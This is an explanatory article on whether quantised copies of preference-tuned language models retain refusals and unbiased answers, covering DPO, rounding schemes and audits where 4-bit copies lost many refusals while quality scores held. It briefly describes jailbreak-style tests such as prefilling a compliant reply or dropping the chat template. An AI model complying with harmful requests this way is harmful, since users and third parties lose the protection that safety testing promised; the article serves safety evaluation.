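# Whether a quantised preference-tuned model keeps its alignment, and how training-data quality and reward-model accuracy bear on it

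## What preference tuning and quantisation do to a model

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers usually train and test a model with 16 bits for each weight. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, most often 8 or 4, by rounding each to one of a few allowed values. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits but a little under 4 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop to hold.

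People therefore often run a copy that the model's developer did not test. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, and that a third party often makes them with a single command. Whoever makes the copy tends to check that it is still capable but assume that it still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, says that teams deploying compressed models likewise look at quality scores first and test safety directly later, if at all.

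Alignment retention is how far a quantised copy of a model still behaves as training taught its 16-bit original to behave, in refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and giving the responses people prefer. Suppose a developer trains a chat model to decline requests for help with a burglary, finds that it declines 95% of them at 16 bits, and publishes that figure. If a volunteer then rounds the weights to 4 bits and uploads the smaller file, nobody has measured how often the new version declines. The quality of the preference data and the accuracy of the reward model might plausibly affect retention.

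### Preference tuning, step by step

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that continues text. It has no settled tendency to answer questions, let alone refuse them. Preference tuning creates these tendencies by training the model to give the responses that people, or an AI judge, prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early form of the procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard.

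Preference tuning starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a sample of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did the human work, and this stage used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model, called a policy, assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller judges which are better. In each pair, $y_w$ stands for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs.

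Human labellers cannot score every response that a model produces during training, so a reward model stands in for them. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to preferences:

$$P(\text{response 1 preferred to response 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

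Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

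$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model itself. It generates responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has a second term:

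$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference, normally the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training drifts towards odd text that scores well, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on.

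Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

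where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss yields a loss for the language model directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

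At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 7. The bracket becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. The DPO gradient gives a pair the most weight when the model misorders it badly and less as the order improves, so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 12.

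PPO and DPO both keep the tuned model's outputs close to those of the model it started from, but they constrain its weights only indirectly. Their formulas don't determine how large the change in the weights is compared with the rounding error that quantisation adds.

### Good data and accurate reward models

"Training-data quality" covers several properties of a preference dataset. One is label noise, the share of pairs in which the recorded preference is wrong. Some noise is unavoidable because people disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where labellers picked the best of four continuations, the researchers agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summarisation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each labeller independently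 picks the better response with the same probability, that probability is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong. This estimate is crude, since some pairs are obvious and others are toss-ups.

Experimenters can also add noise deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, using the same random seed so that every training method gets the same corrupted data. In real datasets the amount of noise is unknown, and at best it can be estimated by comparing the labels with another judge's. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining 20–30% is only a rough estimate of noise, because the reward model makes mistakes too and some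 pairs hold two nearly identical responses. It still suggests that widely used data contains substantial noise, and the same study found that misordered pairs make the tuned model worse.

Coverage is the range of prompts and responses that the data includes. Requests for information made up 37–51% of the four general datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning came to 2–6% each. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if a good response never appears among the compared pairs, a DPO step does not change its probability. In a real network all responses share the same weights, so training on some does change the probabilities of others, and the theorem is better read as meaning that DPO has no explicit signal to promote what the data lacks. If a dataset has few harmful requests, refusal therefore depends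 largely on how the model happens to generalise.

Response quality is how good the responses are, regardless of which one is labelled as preferred. A model can learn little from a correctly labelled pair if both responses are poor. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses consistently raised DPO's results, whereas changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Dataset builders can improve the chosen responses without changing any labels. For example, HH-Golden, one of the datasets in *PLC-DPO*, keeps the prompts of an older collection and replaces its preferred responses with better ones.

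Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Models that did well on the earlier RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on the new one. The best model in the comparison averaged 84.1%, but it scored 96.7% on safety prompts and 66.3% on following precise instructions, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a reward model judges any one kind of behaviour.

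Reward-model accuracy does not measure how much higher the model scores the preferred response. A margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5, although the two would affect reinforcement learning quite differently. DPO has no separate reward model, but the term $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit one, and researchers can measure its accuracy on held-out pairs in the same way.

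### Rounding a block of weights

Quantisation works on small blocks of weights, typically 32 to 128 at a time. In a smaller example block of eight weights, the largest absolute value is 0.70. The simplest 4-bit scheme divides that value by 7 to get a step of 0.10, then divides every weight by the step and rounds to the nearest whole number between −7 and 7. The file stores those whole numbers and the step, which engineers call the scale. To use the weights, the program multiplies each whole number by the scale. At 8 bits, the same weights use whole numbers from −127 to 127 and a step of 0.0055.

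| Original weight | 4-bit whole number | Restored, 4-bit | Restored, NF4 | Restored, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| −0.36 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.368 | −0.358 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.072 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.199 | −0.209 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| −0.54 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.487 | −0.540 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.308 | 0.331 |

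The rounding error is the difference between the restored weight and the original. At 4 bits it reaches 0.04 in this block and cannot exceed half a step, or 0.05. At 8 bits the step is eighteen times smaller, so the errors are close to zero. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that a step of $\Delta$ produces an error variance of about $\Delta^2/12$, so each extra bit cuts the variance roughly fourfold.

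The blocks are small to limit the effect of outliers. If the largest weight here were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the step would be 1.0. Of the other seven weights, −0.54 would round to −1 and the rest to zero. Because each block has its own scale, an extreme weight reduces precision only for the other weights in its block.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4, the format used in the fourth column. Trained weights mostly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around zero, so evenly spaced values put too many of the available values at the extremes, where there are few weights. NF4 takes its sixteen values from the quantiles of a normal distribution, with the aim that each value represents an equal share of the weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.08 or 0.09 apart near zero, and 0.30 apart between −1 and −0.70. In the table, the error on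 −0.36 drops from 0.04 to under 0.01, while the error on −0.54, which falls in a wide gap, grows to 0.05.

Quantising a finished model without retraining it is called post-training quantisation. The names GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF recur in the literature. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far, using a sample of calibration text to judge which errors matter most. AWQ uses calibration text to find the channels of weights that most affect the layer's output, then rescales them before rounding to reduce their rounding error. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and supports a family of rounding schemes.

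Older GGUF schemes such as Q4_0 and Q8_0 divide weights into blocks of 32, and each block has one scale. The newer "K-quants" group 256 weights into a super-block made up of smaller blocks. Q4_K_M, a common K-quant, keeps most of the model at 4 bits and some key parts at 6. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) reports that llama.cpp's tools have absorbed ideas from GPTQ and AWQ, so the families overlap.

The label "4-bit" covers methods and group sizes that produce different weights from the same original model. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) alone uses GPTQ with groups of 64, 128 and 256 weights, AWQ with groups of 128, and plain rounding with groups of 128. The number of bits stored per weight also varies, because the scales take space. Kaya counts 4.50 bits for plain 4-bit rounding in groups of 64, 5.00 in groups of 32, and 8.50 for the 8-bit version. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits, but Kaya's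 Q4_K_M files of smaller models came to 5.00.

### The arithmetic of double quantisation

Scales are a real expense at 4 bits. With one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights, Dettmers and colleagues calculate an overhead of 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, an eighth on top of the 4 bits that carry the weight itself. Double quantisation shrinks the overhead by quantising the scales too. It gathers them into blocks of 256, subtracts their mean (they are all positive, so this centres them on zero) and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit scale of the second level per block. The new cost is

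$$\frac{8}{64} + \frac{32}{64 \times 256} = 0.125 + 0.002 \approx 0.127 \text{ bits per weight}$$

The second fraction is tiny because 16,384 weights share one second-level scale. The saving is 0.5 − 0.127 = 0.373 bits per weight. For a model with 65 billion weights, that is about 3 GB, the figure in the QLoRA paper. For 7 billion weights, it is 0.373 × 7,000,000,000 / 8 bytes, or about 0.33 GB, which reduces the model from 3.94 GB to 3.61 GB.

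4-bit rounding cuts a model's size by more than two thirds, and double quantisation cuts what remains by about 8%. It also introduces errors in the scales, each of which stretches or shrinks all 64 weights in a block by the same proportion, whereas rounding the weights shifts each one separately. At 8 bits the scale error is small, and Dettmers and colleagues saw no loss on language modelling and general task scores, though these do not measure refusal. K-quants in GGUF also store their scales in compressed form, so many people use a version of double quantisation without knowing the term.

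### Adapters, and the order of the work

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix $W$ and an input $X$, the layer computes

$$Y = XW + s\,X L_1 L_2$$

where $L_1$ is tall and thin, $L_2$ is short and wide, and $s$ is a constant. The pair is an adapter, and the shared inner dimension is its rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train, against 16.8 million in the matrix. In one 7-billion-parameter example from the QLoRA paper, the adapters took up 26 MB and the 4-bit base model 5,048 MB. Preference tuning with DPO or PPO can train adapters just as it trains full weights.

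An adapter can stay separate, which adds a little computation, or be merged into the model by adding $sL_1L_2$ to $W$ once. Separate adapters suit a service that runs many variants of one base model; *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of them at once. Merging gives an ordinary model with no added delay. Adapter training, quantisation and any merging are commonly done in one of three orders, which expose the trained behaviour to rounding in different ways.

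Most 4-bit downloads are made by tuning a model at 16 bits and then quantising it. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a 7-billion-parameter model was tuned with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, then converted to Q4_K_M and published. The report estimates that this reduced storage by about 70% and retained over 90% of task performance. Quantisation in this order rounds the finished weights, including whatever preference tuning changed in them, and no training follows to correct the resulting errors.

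In its original form, QLoRA trains 16-bit adapters on a frozen 4-bit base model and keeps the two separate. The base is stored in NF4, and the program converts each matrix back to 16 bits whenever it needs it. The adapters are not quantised, and they can learn to offset some of the base's rounding errors because those errors are present throughout training. However, the effect of quantisation is harder to measure because no 16-bit original of the tuned model exists. A fair comparison requires repeating the same tuning on a 16-bit base.

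Merging the adapters into the base model and then quantising yields a single small file, and it rounds the adapters' contribution along with the base weights. If the adapters are trained on a 4-bit base and then merged into its 16-bit version, the base weights also differ slightly from those used in training. *QA-LoRA* (2023) avoids rounding a second time by keeping the adapter's contribution constant within each group of weights, so merging changes only the offset stored for that group and leaves the 4-bit integers unchanged.

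Results from one order of preference tuning and quantisation may not apply to another, because QLoRA with separate adapters never rounds the weights trained to produce refusals.

### Measuring alignment retention

The most direct measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Older tests decide whether a request was fulfilled by searching the reply for phrases such as "I cannot", while newer ones have a second language model judge the request and reply together. Kaya's judge sorts replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and counts the first two as fulfilling the request. The rate depends a good deal on the judge. In one of Kaya's tests, which made the model begin its reply with the first few words of a compliant answer, the judge found harm in 21.1% of one model's replies, and a human labeller found it in 38.3%.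 Many of those replies had only begun to comply when the length limit cut them off. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to use the difference between an original model and its quantised copy under the same judge.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a second measure has to count refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, a common benchmark, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Kaya also uses 210 benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to trick a model into answering a request it would otherwise refuse. A quantised copy that refuses more of both the harmful and the harmless requests has become more cautious overall without getting better at telling them apart.

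Neither measure tests whether the model's ordinary answers are still good. For that, researchers use a preference win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins when a person or an AI judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The rate always depends on the opponent and the judge. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites the comparison in which GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of about 61% on summaries and PPO 57%, with the caution that the wording of the judge's instructions affected such figures. For alignment retention, the natural opponent is the quantised model's 16-bit original, and a win rate of 50% means parity.

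Win rates and refusal rates are averages, so they can stay the same while individual answers change. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to explain the circle of fifths. After "The circle of fifths is a", the 16-bit model gave "musical" a probability of 46.1% and "visual" 14.9%. The 4-bit AWQ copy gave them 17.4% and 32.4%. It wrote "visual" and went on to describe a circle divided into 360 degrees. Quantisation lowered the model's score on a common-sense test only slightly, from 75.2% to 74.8%.

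The margin is the chosen option's lead over its alternative, here 31 percentage points before rounding. A flip is a decision that differs between the original and the copy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure for questions with right answers, counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its copy gets five of those wrong but five others right, accuracy stays at 70% and the flip rate is 10%. Across six quantisation schemes, Dutta and colleagues found accuracy within 2% of the original and flips of up to 13.6%. The idea extends to refusals, where a flip is a prompt that one version refuses and the other fulfils.

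The flip rate counts label changes in either direction, so a high rate is not by itself evidence that alignment has weakened. Kaya's 8-bit copies of three models changed the judged label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies changed by about one percentage point or less, well within chance. A developer deciding whether to release the copy will care more about that overall rate than about individual flips, though a flip may matter to a user who sends that particular prompt.

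A quantised copy can also improve on one measure and worsen on another. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that instruction following, refusal and resistance to prompts that invite deception degraded independently. An AWQ copy scored 5.7 points lower than the original on a test of following explicit instructions, but its rate of compliance with harmful requests fell by 3.7 points. A plain 4-bit copy lost only one point on the same test, but its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 4.3 points and its rate of deception by 11.

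## The case that quantisation weakens alignment unnoticed

Some researchers argue that quantisation can remove part of what preference tuning taught a model while the copy still passes every routine check. Their argument starts with what quantisation methods optimise. For each layer, GPTQ looks for rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that minimise

$$\lVert XW - X\hat{W} \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text and $W$ is the original weight matrix. This is the squared difference between the layer's old and new outputs. AWQ, too, is guided by a layer's output on calibration text. K-quants choose which matrices get extra bits by measured error on capability data, as Ferrara points out in *QuantiBias* (2026).

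None of these objectives has a term for refusing harmful requests or treating social groups fairly, and the calibration text may contain no examples of either. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, calibrated their AWQ copies on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If $X$ includes no harmful requests, errors that occur only on such requests do not affect the quantity that GPTQ minimises.

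Perplexity, the usual check on a finished quantised model, has the same gap. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on a sample of text, so it measures how well a model predicts text in general. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose a test text of 100,000 tokens includes 100 where a refusal should begin, and rounding cuts the probability of the right token from 60% to 22% at each of them. The model used to refuse in most of these cases and now usually doesn't. The loss at those 100 tokens rises by 1, but the average loss rises by only 0.001, which raises perplexity by 0.1%.

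Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, put the same idea geometrically. Earlier work traced refusal to a few directions among the thousands of dimensions of a model's activations. Let $\alpha$ be the average signal energy per dimension in those directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding noise spreads evenly, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{all}}$$

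where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. With $\alpha = 0.01$, noise that is negligible for the whole representation is a hundred times larger relative to the signal that controls refusal. Xu and colleagues chose a range for $\alpha$, 0.001 to 0.01, that would account for the gap they observed between perplexity and refusal, so the formula offers a possible explanation and does not confirm it.

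Some proposed remedies are based on this diagnosis. Alignment-aware quantisation adds a safety term to the objective. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes keeping the weights that matter most for fairness and safety at higher precision.

### Refusals lost at stable quality

In June 2026 Kadadekar tested whether a good quality score can stand in for a safety test. The audit covers six models from four families: Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Of its 51 combinations of model and format, 40 are GGUF versions ranging from 16 bits down to Q2_K, five are AWQ and six are GPTQ. Six of the 51 serve as baselines for the other 45. The two largest models have an 8-bit baseline, so their results exclude any change between 16 and 8 bits.

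Each row has a budget of 735 quality prompts, including summaries, questions and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts. The main quality measure is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. The safety prompts consist of 100 direct harmful requests, 120 jailbreak attempts, 50 questions on truthfulness and 198 on social bias.

Kadadekar calls a row "hidden-danger" if quality stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while refusal falls by at least 10 points. A "near-hidden-danger" row also has a refusal drop of at least 10 points but may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine rows meet the first definition and one meets the second.

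| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
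| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies are hidden-danger rows. The other four are all Qwen models. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which covers the same 51 rows, their refusal rates fell by 14 to 48 percentage points, but their quality also fell too much for them to count as hidden. In the worst row, the same report gives a refusal rate of 93.6% for the 16-bit Llama-3.2-1B and 25.5% for its GPTQ copy. A team that tested quality first, and safety only if quality looked poor, would probably have released that copy.

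Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each of six models, for 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This evidence is limited because each correlation rests on a handful of copies of the model. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign in only about 1 pairing in 32. The mixed signs are therefore consistent with no relationship, which would still make quality a poor proxy for safety.

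### Bias changes that cancel out

Averages can also hide changes in social bias. Hua and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with five quantised versions of each, which they made or downloaded, on 13 bias datasets. They counted a behavioural change whenever the overall bias score for a dataset, or for one social category within it, moved by more than chance would explain. About 2% of scores changed this much at 8 bits and 9–13% at 4 bits, depending on the method, which is the source of their figure of four to six times as many changes. The changes went in both directions about equally often.

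Quantisation changed 13–14% of answers on two multiple-choice datasets, and 21% on a dataset of five-turn conversations, without significantly shifting the overall score. The effects on particular groups also offset one another. Across all the quantised models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and biased answers about men rose by 1.6%. In the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, they fell by 10.3% and rose by 7%, respectively. The most extreme results were a 14.1% fall for short people in one quantised version of the 14-billion-parameter model and an 18.6% rise for men in a quantised version of the smallest Qwen model. The paper describes this 33-point spread as occurring within one model, but the two figures come from different models.

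Changes that cancel out do not weaken alignment overall, but *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports a shift towards stereotyped answers. The study used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, all with too little context to answer. A typical question mentions two people from different groups and asks which of them did something wrong, and the right answer is always "unknown". Three models answered every question five times at each of five precisions. The first four columns of figures below show how often the quantised copy chose the stereotype at least once, as a share of the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose it.

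| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Perplexity rise, 4-bit | Perplexity rise, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

The models sampled their answers at random, so a few questions would have gained a stereotypical answer even on a rerun of the original model. The 8-bit column suggests that this effect is below 1%. A smaller number of questions changed in the opposite direction. As precision fell from 16 bits to 3, the average share of stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

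Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantisation damages a learned willingness to withhold judgement, and that the critical threshold for these models lies between 4 and 3 bits. The figures may also have a simpler explanation. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the error variance, so a steep rise between 4 and 3 bits would occur even without a threshold. And because most answers started as "unknown", almost any disturbance would push some of them towards a stereotype. But random guessing among three options would pick the stereotype only a third of the time, and Mistral-7B picked it more often than that at 3 bits, so guessing alone does not explain its result.

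The damage was not always hidden, either. The paper's abstract gives the 4-bit rise in perplexity as under 3% for all three models, but its results range from 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits, anyone who checked Phi-3.5-mini would have seen that something was wrong. Mistral-7B is the better example of unnoticed harm, because its perplexity rose by only a tenth while it gave stereotyped answers to nearly a fifth of the questions it had previously answered without bias. A broader test of quality would have given some warning of the deception that *Jagged Robustness* found in its plain 4-bit copy, because scores on real users' vaguely worded requests fell in all three quantised formats, and most in the 4-bit one.

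Ferrara looked at longer answers, where a model has room to correct a stereotype. In one test, the model had to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. At 16 bits, Gemma-4-31B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 63.4% of its answers. At 2.22 bits per weight, this fell by 27.6 points, and endorsements of the stereotype rose from 28.2% to 45.1%. The standard checks showed little of this change. Refusals of harmful requests dropped by 5.7 points, and the quantised model made no errors on the multiple-choice bias test. When a second AI model judged the answers, the results changed in the same direction, but endorsements rose by 5 points, compared with 17 under the first AI judge.

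Ferrara found no such loss at 4.0 bits and above. In July 2026, the abstract of *QuantiBias* (2026) described increased bias as the main side effect of quantisation in general, but the current version limits the finding to 2.8 bits and below. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found only a slight increase in stereotyping when models generate text, mostly under aggressive compression.

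### The attention cache

The clearest evidence that perplexity and refusal can diverge comes from quantising the attention cache, or KV cache, rather than the weights. This cache stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in each layer, so that the model need not compute them again. In a long conversation it can take up more memory than anything else, and many services compress it. In June 2026 Xu and colleagues quantised the caches of eleven models, left the weights at 16 bits, and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance.

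With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B kept its refusals until the cache was cut to 2 bits, when it lost 91.8% of them. Qwen2.5-7B was already failing at 6 bits, but its perplexity was so high that any check would have caught the failure. These results show that an error can damage refusal without much effect on perplexity. They don't show how often rounding the weights does this, because cache errors arise in stored activations and change with every prompt.

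### Small models, automatic judges and particular builds

Most of the largest losses come from small models. Kadadekar tested no models above the 7-billion-parameter class, and the three losses of more than 50 points were in models with 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Mistral-7B lost 12–16 points. Yet Hua and colleagues found no steady benefit from size between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The safety assessment behind Q-resafe, a method for repairing quantised models, also reported weakened safety in models of ordinary size. Ferrara's 27- and 31-billion-parameter models remained stable at 4 bits, but they were GGUF builds with extra bits for sensitive parts, so their stability could come from the format as easily as from their size. Testing AWQ and GPTQ copies of models with 30 billion parameters or more would separate the two effects.

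The way the studies count refusals matters more. The falls in the table above come from a keyword search, and Banterhearts reports both that count and an AI judge's. For the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refusal falls by 68 points on the keyword count and by 44 on the judge's. For the GPTQ copy of Phi-2, the keyword search found refusals in 3.2% of replies and the judge found them in 41.9%. Kadadekar found that copies with large losses also open their refusals in more varied ways, so a list of stock phrases misses more refusals in those copies. The Mistral-7B rows look least reliable, because the two counts differ by 65 points on that model's Q4_K_M copy.

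Correcting for this shrinks the worst losses but does not remove them. Even by the AI judge's count, refusal changed by as much as 57 points among the AWQ copies and 51 among the GPTQ copies. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten rows changed category. Two AI judges can make the same errors, but those errors need not exaggerate the harm. In Kaya's test of a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with the start of a compliant reply already written, harmful answers increased by 6.2 points according to the judge and by 19.4 according to human labels, though the human figure has a wide margin of error. The flip rates for bias call for more caution. Hua and colleagues had a person check the safety classifier that labelled open-ended answers, and only 64% of the changes it flagged were real. Their check did not cover the conversation dataset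 that produced the 21% figure. The 13–14% figure for multiple-choice questions does not depend on the classifier.

The strongest objection is that the severe losses may come from how particular copies were built and run, rather than from the rounding itself. None of the 22 GGUF copies at Q4_K_M or above in Kadadekar's matrix is a hidden-danger row, and the refusal rate measured by the judge never moved by more than 2.7 points. The severe losses are concentrated in the AWQ and GPTQ copies, which ran in different software from their baselines. The baselines and GGUF copies ran in llama.cpp through Ollama, the AWQ copies in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ copies in AutoGPTQ. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) also lists the quality scores of the AWQ and GPTQ copies as separate additions to an older set of runs. Individual builds can also fail. One of Kaya's GPTQ copies was so badly damaged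 that its loss rose by 9.3 per token, and Kaya excluded it.

The quality scores suggest that something besides rounding changed. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.5 points of BERTScore and 27 points of ROUGE-L, a measure of the word sequences an answer shares with a reference. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the copy writing fluent harmful answers where the original had given short refusals. But the quality prompts were ordinary tasks such as summaries and classification, so the original had little to refuse. Rounding rarely makes a model's summaries much better, so a difference in prompt format or answer length seems a more likely cause.

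Prompt format could also account for some of the lost refusals. Hua and colleagues note that leaving out the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, can work as a jailbreak. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the audit. Running the 16-bit originals in the same software with the same prompts, and counting their refusals, would test it. Kadadekar loaded 16-bit originals alongside the AWQ and GPTQ copies, but used them to study the models' internal activity and did not report their refusal rates in that software.

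## The case that 8-bit and good 4-bit copies stay aligned

Every llama.cpp copy at Q4_K_M or above in Kadadekar's audit stayed close to its original, although some AWQ and GPTQ copies lost most of their refusals. Other researchers consider the llama.cpp result normal. They think 8-bit and careful 4-bit quantisation barely change a strongly aligned model, and that serious damage starts at 3 or 2 bits.

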